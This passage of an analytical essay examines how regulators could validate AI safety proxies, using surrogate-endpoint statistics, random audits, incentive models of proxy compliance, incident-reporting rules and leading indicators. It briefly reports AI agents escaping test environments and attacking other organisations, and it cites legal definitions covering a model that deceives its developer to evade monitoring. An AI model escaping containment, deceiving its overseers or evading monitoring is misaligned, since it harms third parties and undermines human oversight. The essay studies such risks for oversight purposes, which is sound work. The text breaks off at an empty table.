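
| Level | What is compared | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Automatic and human marks for the same answers | Experts agree with the marker about which replies are refusals |
| Cross-system | Rankings of different models | Models with higher refusal rates hold up better when experts attack them |
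| Unit | Score and outcome for the same user | Among users who met equally many refusals, misuse does not depend on which version they had |
| Trial | Effects of many changes on the score and on the outcome | Changes that raise the refusal rate more also reduce misuse more |

Developers usually check proxies at the output and cross-system levels. Schultzberg argues that deciding to release a change without an A/B test requires trial-level evidence. Prentice's criterion applies at the unit level, and Schultzberg proves that satisfying this criterion neither guarantees trial-level surrogacy nor depends on it.

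Meeting Prentice's criterion does not guarantee that an evaluation score will predict whether a company's next change will please customers. Suppose the company's changes affect customers only through the quality that the evaluation measures, but half of the changes involve a kind of quality that customers like and half involve a kind that annoys them. The criterion would hold exactly for whichever change the company studied. But if the size of the gain in the score is unrelated to the kind of quality, the next change would have a 50% chance of pleasing customers whether it raised the score by one point or by two.

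A score can also fail Prentice's criterion and still let the company predict the average effect of each change perfectly. Suppose that every change improves the average outcome by exactly as much as it improves the average score, but each user's score contains random error. The score then fails the criterion, because knowing which version a user had would still help to predict that user's outcome once the score is known.

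### A rule for releasing, testing or dropping a change

Schultzberg turns trial-level evidence into a rule with three possible decisions. The company chooses how often it will tolerate a mistake, say 10% of the time. It releases a change based on the evaluation alone if the score implies at most a 10% chance that the change fails to help users. It drops the change if the score implies at most a 10% chance that it helps. Otherwise, it runs an A/B test.

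His running example is a support chatbot. The evaluation measures the share of its replies that resolve a problem correctly, and the outcome is the share of customers whose problems really are resolved, without a human taking over or the customer coming back within a week. In his invented figures, the average past change raised the evaluation score by 0.5 percentage points and real resolutions by 0.05 points. If the effects follow a bell curve, the company can predict the effect of a new change from its measured gain, x:

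predicted effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

A change that raises the score by 2.94 points has a predicted effect of about 0.28 points. The true effect varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points, which leaves a 10% chance that it is zero or negative. The company can therefore ship changes that gain at least 2.94 points and, by a similar calculation, drop those that lose at least 3.02. 14% of changes reach the upper threshold and 6% reach the lower one, so the other 80% still need an A/B test.

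These figures assume a fairly strong relationship, with a trial-level R² of 0.6. If R² were 0.3, a change would have to gain 4.84 points to pass, and fewer than 3% would. The rule gives less weight to a weaker proxy, which is an advantage over a fixed pass mark.

### Measurement noise

A company has to estimate R² from past changes, and both of its measurements contain random error because the evaluation uses a limited number of tasks and the A/B test a limited number of users. This error makes the effects look more scattered than they are, so the relationship looks weaker than it is.

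In the chatbot example, the true effects on the evaluation have a variance of 4, and measurement error adds 1. The share of the observed variance that is real is therefore 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. For real resolutions, the true variance is 0.09 and the error adds another 0.09, so the share is 0.5. The observed R² is then:

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24

A company that ignored the noise might abandon a useful evaluation. Schultzberg proposes subtracting the error variance, which the company can estimate from the size of each test. He checked this in a simulation with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal. The uncorrected estimates of R² averaged about 0.13, and the corrected ones about 0.53.

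The correction can also produce large errors. If the company ran A/B tests only on changes that had already passed some informal check, the remaining scores may vary so little that the subtraction removes too much. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this makes a true R² of 0.6 appear as 1. This matters for AI safety because developers rarely release their failed versions to users.

### When the judge treats two versions differently

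Random error shrinks as a company adds more tasks, but bias does not. If an AI judge is slightly worse at recognising good answers from a model's new version, it can make an improvement look like a decline.

Suppose that the old chatbot answers 63% of questions well and the new one 65%, a real gain of 2.0 points. The judge passes 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because it dislikes their style. It also wrongly passes 5% of bad answers from both. With 10,000 answers from each version, the count would be:

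| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 6,300 | 6,500 |
| Good answers that the judge passes | 5,670 | 5,655 |
| Bad answers that the judge passes | 185 | 175 |
| Total passes | 5,855 | 5,830 |

The pass rate falls from 58.55% to 58.30%, so the gain of 2.0 points looks like a loss of 0.25 points. Testing a million answers would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. If the judge had passed 90% of the good answers from both versions, the pass rate would have risen by 1.7 points, slightly too little but in the right direction.

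One known cause of such bias is that AI models tend to give higher scores to their own text. A company can detect the bias by having people mark a sample of answers from the old and new versions, then comparing the judge's error rates on each. Checking the judge only on the old version, or on both versions mixed together, would miss it. A safety regulator has particular reason to ask for separate figures, since safety training often changes how a model phrases its answers.

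### A test on headlines

Schultzberg tried his method on real data from Upworthy, a website that ran thousands of experiments to find which headlines attracted the most clicks. He removed tests with faulty randomisation or too few readers, which left 183 pairs of headlines. GPT-4o mini rated each headline five times for how clearly it told readers what they would get. Schultzberg then compared each pair's difference in ratings with its difference in clicks.

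The corrected R² was 0.023, so the ratings accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the headlines' effects. Both measurements were fairly precise, so noise does not explain the weak relationship. To be approved on its rating alone, a headline would have needed to score 134 points higher than its rival, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Under the rule, all 183 changes therefore had to go to an A/B test.

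The result concerns a commercial product, and Schultzberg deliberately chose measures that do not match. A headline can attract clicks because it is unclear. The test shows that the rule can screen out a precise but irrelevant score. It does not show that AI evaluations in general, or safety evaluations in particular, predict badly. Because the rule approved nothing, the data could not show how often its approvals would have been right. The evidence for that comes only from simulations.

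### Why comparing models is not enough

Schultzberg's warning about mixing different kinds of change may be the most awkward part of his analysis for AI regulation. For example, small edits to a chatbot's instructions might slightly worsen both the score and the outcome, while switching to a new model greatly improves both. Even if a higher score doesn't predict a better outcome within either kind of change, the combined data form two distant clusters, and a line fitted through them makes the relationship look strong. In one of his constructed examples, R² is zero within each kind and 0.81 for the mixture.

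He describes validation across different models as the extreme case of this mistake. Suppose newer models have higher refusal rates than older ones and also resist attackers better. Newer models differ from older ones in many other ways, so the comparison would not show whether training a particular model to refuse more makes it safer, though a regulator might conclude that it does.

To avoid this mistake, a developer has to define the kinds of change before looking at the results and gather separate evidence for each. That takes a lot of data. In Schultzberg's simulations, which set the tolerated error rate at 5%, the actual rate exceeded 5% in 20% of runs based on 100 past changes and in 6% of runs based on 400. A developer might have made that many edits to its instructions or filters, but none has released hundreds of frontier models.

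### Drift and random audits

Relying on a proxy also means collecting less of the evidence that would show when it stops working. Before the chatbot company adopts the rule, it runs an A/B test on every change, so it knows both the score and the outcome. Afterwards it tests only the changes with middling scores. If high scores stop leading to satisfied customers, the company's tests won't reveal it, because the company releases high-scoring changes without testing them.

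Schultzberg simulated such a failure. The company considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period onwards, true gains of more than 2 points on the evaluation make the outcome worse, as they might if developers had learned to optimise for the evaluation instead of the customer. The company still releases about 19 changes per period without a test, and 31% of them do not help customers, although the rule was supposed to keep that share to at most 10%. A statistical monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the failure in only 1.7% of the simulations.

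The remedy is to pick some of the approved changes at random and test them anyway. When the simulated company audited 40% of its approvals, it detected the failure in 96% of the runs, typically three or four periods after the failure began. The selection has to be random so that the audited changes represent all the approved ones. If the company audited only changes that looked suspicious, it would learn little about the rest. The audits need not delay a release, since the company can keep a small share of users on the old version while everyone else gets the new one.

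A regulator could likewise accept a refusal rate as sufficient for most model updates, but pick some at random for a week of attacks by outside experts. The attacks would be a better measure than the refusal rate, though they still wouldn't measure real misuse. With only a few updates each year, the regulator would have to audit a large share of them to notice a problem quickly.

### Provisional approval

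The FDA kept using surrogates after the arrhythmia trial. In 1992 it created the accelerated approval programme for drugs that treat serious conditions and meet a need existing treatments do not. A company can win approval by showing that its drug affects a surrogate, such as tumour size, in a way that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It then has to run a confirmatory trial that measures the benefit itself. If the trial fails, or the company does not carry it out properly, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

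The programme sometimes works as intended. The FDA approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed the growth of tumours, and revoked that approval in 2011 after further trials failed to show that patients lived longer.

Accelerated approval has a mixed record. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed up 46 uses of cancer drugs that received it between 2013 and 2017. By 2023, 29 of them (63%) had regular approval, 10 (22%) had been withdrawn and 7 (15%) were still undecided. Confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for only 20 (43%). Some uses gained regular approval without a demonstrated clinical benefit because the FDA sometimes accepts another surrogate in the confirmatory trial.

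Provisional approval can also lower the standard for the initial decision. In 2021 the FDA used the programme to approve Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, because it cleared protein deposits from the brain. None of the 11 members of the agency's advisory committee had recommended approval. The manufacturer, Biogen, dropped the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial before it could show whether patients benefited.

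Starting confirmatory trials before approval seems to help. The FDA reached a final decision sooner when companies had done so, and it withdrew about the same share of drugs as when they had not. Congress has since allowed the agency to require that a trial be under way before it grants approval.

An AI regulator could similarly accept an unproven safety score for a limited period, provided the developer had already begun studying whether the score predicts successful attacks. This would partly answer the complaint that validation takes too long. It would work less well when the developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that define a trained model), because nobody can recall the copies. Even if the study finished after the model had left the market, the regulator could use the results to decide whether to accept the same score for later models.

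### When the outcome is a catastrophe

The main objection to this view is that it requires past cases, and there are none for the worst outcomes. The arrhythmia investigators could compare death rates after ten months because 22 of the 725 patients on placebo had died. There is no comparable series of biological attacks carried out with AI. If regulators insisted on proof that a refusal rate predicts such attacks, they could never use refusal rates.

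Supporters can reply that developers should first validate the proxy against an intermediate outcome, one that is closer to the harm than the proxy is but common enough to measure safely. For misuse, this could be the share of expert attackers who obtain a workable plan for a harmless substitute task within a week. A developer could make many changes to a model's safeguards, measure how each change affects the refusal rate and the attackers' success rate, and calculate the trial-level R² between the two effects.

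This would be most useful for rejecting bad proxies. Suppose the refusal rate is connected to real attacks only through attackers' success, and the relationships are roughly linear. The R² for the whole chain is then the product of the R² values for its links. If the refusal rate accounts for 30% of the variation in attackers' success, it can account for at most 30% of the variation in real attacks, however closely success in the experiment matches success in the world. A regulator could discard a weak proxy without waiting for a disaster.

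The reply is much less convincing as a way to approve a proxy, because a strong first link leaves the second untested. In the arrhythmia trial, the extra heartbeats were themselves an intermediate outcome. They had a plausible connection to sudden death, and there was good evidence that patients who had more of them were at greater risk, but the drugs still killed people. Similarly, an AI safeguard that stops experts on a substitute task might fail against attackers with more time, more money or a different goal.

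The standard is easier to meet for harms that are already common, such as fraud, biased decisions and bad medical advice. Developers can count these in ordinary use and compare the counts across many changes to a model. For catastrophic risks, regulators could at least ask developers to state which steps between the proxy and the outcome they have tested, and to justify the others with separate evidence about how attacks happen.

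## The view that regulators should rely on outcomes and independent checks

Even a safety score proven to predict harm would not help a regulator much if the regulated company could choose how to produce it. Developers usually pick their own tests, run them and decide what to publish. Critics argue that this rewards visible compliance, whether or not anyone is safer. They want regulators to rely instead on outcomes after release, through incident reports and liability (the duty to pay for harm), and on independent audits.

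This argument applies even when no one lies. The hypothetical developer could report its 99.2% refusal rate honestly and then stop spending on safeguards, because better ones would cost money and the regulator would see no difference.

### Why a vendor stops at the visible minimum

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, work this out in an economic model of a vendor that sells an AI system and a customer that uses it. The vendor moves first. It chooses its auditability, which is how easily outsiders can examine the system through documentation, logs and test access. It also chooses how much to spend on mitigation, the work that makes harm less likely. The customer sees both choices and buys the system if its auditability reaches a fixed minimum, which a procurement rule or a certification scheme might set. The customer then decides how closely to monitor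 the system. If harm follows, the regulator can penalise the vendor only when there is evidence.

Auditability (t) and monitoring (m) both make evidence more likely. In the simplest version:

chance of evidence = 1 − exp(−(t + m))

Monitoring costs the customer money, and it is worthwhile only if the customer can use the evidence, for example to demand compensation or threaten to leave. That threat is weak once a company has built its software and routines around one vendor. Burnat and Davidson therefore divide the customer's recoverable share of losses by 1 + s, where s is the cost of switching. The customer recovers half as much when s = 1 as it would if switching were free, and a tenth as much when s = 9.

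The vendor anticipates this and makes its system only as auditable as the sale requires, because more auditability would cost money and help produce evidence against it. It spends on mitigation until an extra dollar would save only a dollar in expected penalties. A safer system also attracts less monitoring, which gives the vendor a small extra reason to mitigate. The result is proxy compliance, in which the vendor meets the auditability minimum but mitigates less than society would want, since harm hurts people whether or not anyone can prove who caused it.

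### What produces the fall to zero

In Burnat and Davidson's example, the chance of harm is 0.6 without mitigation and the minimum auditability is 0.2. They set almost everything else to 1. The vendor's best choice is then:

mitigation = 1 − exp(−(0.2 + m)) ÷ (1 + m) + Δ

Here Δ is the extra exposure to penalties that independent audits create. Mitigation cannot exceed 0.6, and expected harm is 0.6 minus mitigation.

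| | Switching cost | Δ | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked-in customer, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Portability only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Portability and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

A customer locked in to one vendor does little monitoring, so evidence emerges only about a fifth of the time and the vendor has little to fear. Portability, which lets customers take their data, prompts and tools to another vendor, makes monitoring more worthwhile. Adding the audit raises the vendor's exposure so much that the vendor removes the risk entirely, which leaves the customer with nothing to monitor.

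The audit accounts for nearly all of the reduction in harm. By Burnat and Davidson's formula, harm reaches zero once Δ is at least 0.42, whatever the switching cost, so the audit would have achieved this without portability. Portability alone would leave expected harm at 0.21, even if switching were free. A weak audit with a Δ of 0.1 would cut harm to 0.28 for a locked-in customer, about the same reduction as portability achieves.

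The zero also depends on generous assumptions. With Δ at 1, the vendor is as exposed to penalties as it would be if the regulator detected and punished every harm. The penalty equals the full social cost of the harm, whereas the EU AI Act caps fines regardless of the damage. With a penalty a quarter as large, expected harm would be 0.27 even with both reforms. The example also assumes that each unit of mitigation removes the same amount of risk until none is left, which is rarely true of real safeguards. Burnat and Davidson describe the numbers as illustrative. They model a single vendor at a single moment and assume that everyone knows how risky the system is.

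Their equations do not support abandoning visible requirements, either. If the customer stayed locked in and nobody audited the vendor, but the minimum auditability rose from 0.2 to 0.5, expected harm would fall from 0.37 to 0.19, a bigger improvement than portability brings. Harm would fall because this requirement makes evidence easier to find. A requirement to score well on a benchmark would not necessarily do that, so the equations support requiring access and logs more strongly than requiring high scores.

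### Liability and reporting duties

Burnat and Davidson also consider liability that depends on the harm itself, so that the vendor pays whenever harm occurs and gains less by keeping evidence scarce. They present this as a benchmark, since no existing law works so cleanly. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, withdrawn in October 2025, would have made a company's fault easier to prove but would not have made companies pay for every harm. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and does not require proof of fault, but the injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. Much of the proof is likely to be in the vendor's logs, so the vendor's control over evidence matters again.

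Liability also cannot cover damage beyond what the company and its insurers can pay. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for AI disasters that cost more than about $50 billion. They suggest that the companies building the most advanced models might need a mutual insurer of their own, with governments covering the largest losses.

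A duty to report incidents gives the regulator evidence that doesn't depend on the customer's monitoring. In Burnat and Davidson's model, the duty's strength is the share of incidents that reach the regulator in usable form, multiplied by the penalty that follows. If a fifth do and the penalty is 0.5, the duty cuts harm from 0.37 to 0.28, the same as the weak audit. If only one in 50 does, harm falls only to 0.36. A reporting law can therefore achieve almost nothing if companies miss most incidents or the regulator does not act on the reports.

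### What companies have to report

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

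California's definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrower in most respects but includes one kind of event that need not have hurt anybody. It covers:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

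Developers have 15 days to report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. An earlier version of the act tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

These definitions leave gaps. If a model escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers without injuring anyone, California would not count this as a reportable loss of control. It might count as deception, but only if the model had tricked its developer and the developer judged that catastrophic risk had materially increased. The developer makes that judgement first and has an interest in the result.

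### How incident databases distort the picture

Researchers who want to count incidents mostly rely on public databases. The AI Incident Database collects media stories and public submissions about alleged harm or near harm. By October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents drawn from 5,300 reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches reputable media and counts only harm that has occurred, so a near miss could appear in the first database but not the second. Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether a fault that harms users in a thousand separate deployments counts as one incident or a thousand.

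The number of reported incidents can change for several reasons. Suppose that reports rise from 100 to 200 in a year while people use AI three times as much. Reported incidents per use have then fallen by a third. If newspapers also became more interested in AI and reported 15% of incidents instead of 10%, the true number rose from 1,000 to about 1,330, and the true rate per use fell by 56%, although a regulator who saw only the reports would think that the problem had doubled.

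Under-reporting starts inside companies. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Even an honest company that relied only on its monitors could not report those incidents.

Public-health agencies have the same difficulties with disease, because many patients never get tested and results arrive late. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply public-health methods to AI incidents. They use report dates to estimate when incidents happened, divide the counts by a measure of use, and adjust for media attention. They sort each kind of incident into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". A regulator might respond differently to each phase, such as by monitoring a rare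 harm more closely and requiring audits for one that has become routine.

Self-driving cars allow an unusually good check on this approach, because California requires companies to report every test collision within ten days and declare the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The official record had at least one collision every month, but the database had no incidents in more than half of the months. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, and shifting one of them by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not make it statistically significant. When they assigned phases from each source separately, the phases agreed in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance (a kappa of 0.06). They count 85 months in a period that spans 74, so the exact figures may need a small correction,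 but this is unlikely to make the agreement much stronger.

Incident reports in the self-driving data arrived an average of 170 days after the event. The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while companies drove more miles, so incidents per million miles appeared to fall. That decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), and it does not show that the cars became safer.

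Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should assign the phases, with the statistics as one input. They show how an expert could use the database and knowledge of the industry to spot the main changes in California, such as the arrival and departure of the company Cruise. They did this reasoning themselves and also had the official record, so the test was not blind. The changes they identified were in the number of cars on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

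Deepfakes are harder to study because nobody knows how many of them people make. Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a proxy for use. After adjustment for this proxy, the series of 296 incidents showed a lasting rise from March 2022, whereas the raw count surged only in 2023. The earlier signal is encouraging, but they found it in hindsight, with data up to September 2025. They also relied partly on judgement to label the period after March 2022. Their full set of rules classified it as "endemic and mitigated", but they changed this to "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk at a structural level. A regulator would probably respond very differently to those two labels.

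### Incidents compared with use

Insurers need a similar measure, something like deaths per mile driven. Trout and colleagues report an attempt to build one by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the lead author's employer. The company combined media reports, lawsuits, and enforcement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic into an index of incidents, and user numbers, messages, computing volume and business spending into an index of use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350% a year. Over the two years, incidents rose roughly fourfold and use about nineteenfold, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80%.

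The fall still appears under most changes to the inputs. When the company removed any one data source, the 2025 ratio was still between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. But there are only three yearly figures, and some sources have no data for 2023. The incident index also mixes harm, alleged harm, and harm that the companies prevented, so a developer that bans more accounts raises the index even if it has made its product safer.

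The closest like-for-like comparison shows much less improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT rose 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by only about 12%. As Trout and colleagues suggest, better detection might explain part of the increase in moderation, but it is hard to tell how much because OpenAI controls the detection.

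Even if the 80% figure is right, a regulator would have little reason to relax. The index of incidents still almost quadrupled, and the harm people suffer depends on the number of incidents, not their rate. The ratio also weights every incident equally, while Trout and colleagues think the worst losses are growing. They contrast a refund policy that an airline's chatbot invented in 2022 with the wrongful-death lawsuits of 2025 and 2026.

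### When the outcome comes too late

A regulator that waited for outcomes would learn that a model could cause a catastrophe only after it had caused one. A clean record would be weak evidence of safety. After three years without an attack, the yearly chance of one could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that the chance was below 1%, the regulator would need about 300 years without an attack, with the same model and the same attackers throughout.

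Insurers have a strong commercial interest in outcome data, but even they don't plan to rely on it alone. Trout and colleagues argue that AI changes too fast for past losses to predict future ones, so they want insurers to base prices partly on test performance, which is a proxy.

Supporters of outcomes and audits can accept all this and make a more modest proposal, that regulators keep the proxies and check them against independent evidence. An audit can establish whether a company measured its proxy fairly, without anyone having to be harmed first. Suppose an auditor writes 500 new weapons prompts for the hypothetical model. If the developer's 99.2% refusal rate holds for these prompts, the auditor should see about four failures. Fifteen would be very unlikely by chance, so the regulator would have good reason to doubt the figure or the developer's choice of prompts.

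The auditor would still be measuring refusals and could not establish that they prevent attacks. For common harms, outcome data can help test such a link. If a developer's fraud tests improve every year while confirmed fraud per user keeps rising, something is wrong with the tests or how people use them. For catastrophic risks, the regulator has only near misses and audits to rely on, including random audits of the kind Schultzberg recommends for decisions based on a proxy.

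This seems to be the most defensible version of the view, but it depends on the auditors and on enforcement. Burnat and Davidson concede that an audit can become a form of proxy compliance, since auditors and their clients both benefit from looking rigorous. A duty to commission audits also achieves little if the authorities barely enforce it, as New York City's hiring law shows.

### The checks that exist so far

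In the United States, Illinois will require audits starting in 2028, and California has provided for a registry of auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to accept outside evaluators embedded in their companies. These pledges are weaker than a legal right of access because the companies can withdraw them.

In July 2026 the European AI Office presented 19 expert organisations with a proposal for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. The Office published its response to the experts' comments in October and may still change its position.

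The Office has also begun to use its power to demand information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported in August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The Office asked about safety, and it also asked companies that had not published summaries of their training data to supply them and explain how they comply with copyright law. According to Mondaq, the Commission can fine a company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer, and in serious cases the Office can restrict a model's sale.

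In November, the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports the reasons given by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. The Commission had received incident reports and learned of some cases from the press, but it had no overall picture, so it asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen also said that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

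Her account differs slightly from the one officials gave in the summer. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes an official as saying that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before these became public. Both accounts can be true, because companies may report the cases they know about and miss others. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked how the two companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If those reports are right, incident data could become less complete just as regulators come to depend on it.

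The law may also not cover every incident during testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the AI Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official said that the Act also applies if a model leaves its test environment and affects the European market. A court may eventually have to decide.

Independent checks also need staff. Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. According to Uuk, Pour Demain also co-signed an open letter whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and ask the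 EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

The Commission may soon open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected this to happen in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

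## What makes an indicator lead a failure

Under all five views, regulators need a measure that changes before a catastrophe. Engineers at refineries and chemical plants have looked for such measures for much longer than AI developers have, and one of their worst accidents followed years of good results on the wrong measure.

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. The site's recorded injury rate was a third of the industry average, and it had fallen so much in 2004 that BP gave the whole workforce a bonus. Meanwhile, spills and other leaks had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, takes these figures from the official inquiries and observes that BP counted the leaks but did not treat the count as important.

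Most refinery injuries come from falls, vehicle accidents and other hazards that have little to do with explosions. A site can get better at preventing falls without getting any better at keeping flammable liquid in its pipes. Hopkins notes that nobody in the airline industry would judge how safe it is to fly by how often an airline's staff miss work through injury.

After the explosion, an independent panel led by James Baker investigated BP's refineries and criticised the company for relying on lagging indicators. Hopkins thinks this misses the point, because BP could not have judged the risk of an explosion from its injury rate, however early that rate changed. The panel's main recommendation was that BP count fires, explosions, leaks and injuries from the refining process, all of which the panel itself classed as lagging.

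### The same event can lead and lag

In 2006, the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published *Developing process safety indicators* with the chemical industry. For each system that controls a risk, the guide recommends a leading indicator from routine checks and a lagging indicator from incidents. HSE calls this "dual assurance". For a plant's alarms, the leading indicator might be the share tested on schedule, and the lagging indicator might be the number that fail when needed. The pair is more informative than either measure alone. If staff complete every test on time and alarms still fail in use, the tests are probably poor.

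Hopkins found that HSE classifies the same measure differently in different parts of the guide:

| Measure | By HSE's definition | In most of HSE's examples | By HSE's distinction between inputs and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alarm tests done on schedule | Not covered | Leading | Leading |
| Share of alarms that fail a test | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| Number of alarms that fail in use | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

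The Baker report is also inconsistent. It describes lagging indicators as measures of injuries, incidents and damage, but its examples include leaks and alarm failures that may have harmed nobody. Hopkins concludes that the labels "leading" and "lagging" matter little and that companies should measure how well their controls work.

No measure is leading or lagging in itself, but the distinction is useful when applied to one named failure at a time. A leak from a corroded pipe lags the pipe's failure, because the pipe has to fail first, but it leads the fire that starts if the leak ignites. Similarly, a dangerous answer that an attacker gets from an AI model lags the failure of the model's safeguards and leads any attack that uses it. The escapes of AI agents from test environments in 2026 lagged a failure of containment and may turn out to have led a worse failure.

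### Near misses

A leak that does not ignite is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. HSE counts near misses as lagging indicators because they reveal a control that has already failed. It also notes that chance often determines whether such a failure ends in a minor incident or a catastrophe, which is a good reason to treat near misses as warnings of catastrophe.

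Near misses are also frequent enough to show a trend. Texas City could have gone from 2002 to 2004 without an explosion whether it was becoming safer or more dangerous. But leaks rose by 208 over those years, and if they occurred independently, chance alone would rarely change the number by more than about 60. A manager could therefore have been confident that something was getting worse.

Hopkins recommends starting with the harm and moving back along the chain of events only as far as necessary to find something frequent enough to count. A regulator can calculate a yearly death rate for a whole industry, but a single site may go years without a death, so its managers need to count something more common. Where the harm is frequent, it remains the best test. Hopkins gives the example of Chinese coal mines, where thousands of miners died each year at the time. If the mines doubled their safety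 audits and the death rate stayed the same, nobody should conclude that they had become safer.

Not every minor accident is a near miss for a major one. Safety managers have long used the Heinrich triangle, a diagram that shows many minor accidents for each serious one. According to Hopkins, Andrew Hale blames a misreading of this diagram for the belief that minor accidents lead to major ones. A sprained ankle does not show that an explosion nearly happened. Similarly, a fall in the number of rude or inaccurate answers from a chatbot is little evidence that its developer could control a more capable model.

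Some near misses are too unusual to track as a rate. Before an explosion at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, part of the plant became abnormally cold. Hopkins thinks the company should have treated this as a warning, but no one would have had a yearly rate of such events. A regulator that collects near misses therefore needs investigators to examine the unusual ones as well as statisticians to track the common ones.

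### Five conditions for a useful warning

These arguments suggest a practical test. An indicator gives useful warning of a failure if:

- someone has specified the failure
- the indicator changes before the failure happens
- past changes in the indicator have predicted the failure at that delay
- the indicator measures something on a causal path to the failure
- the time between the warning and the failure is longer than the time people need to respond.

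Leaks can lead to an explosion, and the number of leaks at BP's refinery rose early enough for managers to act. BP's injury rate did not measure anything that leads to an explosion. Showing that leaks predict explosions is harder, because one refinery with one explosion is only one case. It would require comparing leaks and later explosions across many refineries.

An indicator that is not part of what causes a failure can still predict it for a while. Suppose newer AI models write longer answers and know more about weapons. Answer length would then predict dangerous knowledge, but only until a developer trained a knowledgeable model to give shorter answers, which would not make it any less dangerous.

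Specifying the failure matters because an indicator may give early warning of one step towards harm but be of little use for the next. A key risk indicator, such as a score on a hacking test, might signal that a model will soon be able to break into company networks. Whether criminals use it that way depends on the model's safeguards and the companies' defences, which the score does not measure.

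### How early the alarm has to sound

AI developers have begun to build warning time into their safety policies. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Google runs "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to each level. It also sets lower "alert thresholds", which leave a safety buffer below each critical level and should flag a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment.

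The size of the buffer depends on how fast capabilities grow and how long people take to react. If a capability doubles every d months, and testing and response together take t months, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in the meantime. Suppose that it doubles every four months, and that testing and response take three months each. The growth is then:

2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

The alarm therefore has to sound when the model reaches 1 ÷ 2.8, or about 35%, of the dangerous level. If the developer waits until the model reaches half the dangerous level, the model will become dangerous four months later, two months before the safeguards are ready.

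Four months is a reasonable central figure, but an uncertain one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The choice of estimate makes a large difference to the alarm:

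| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Alarm as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
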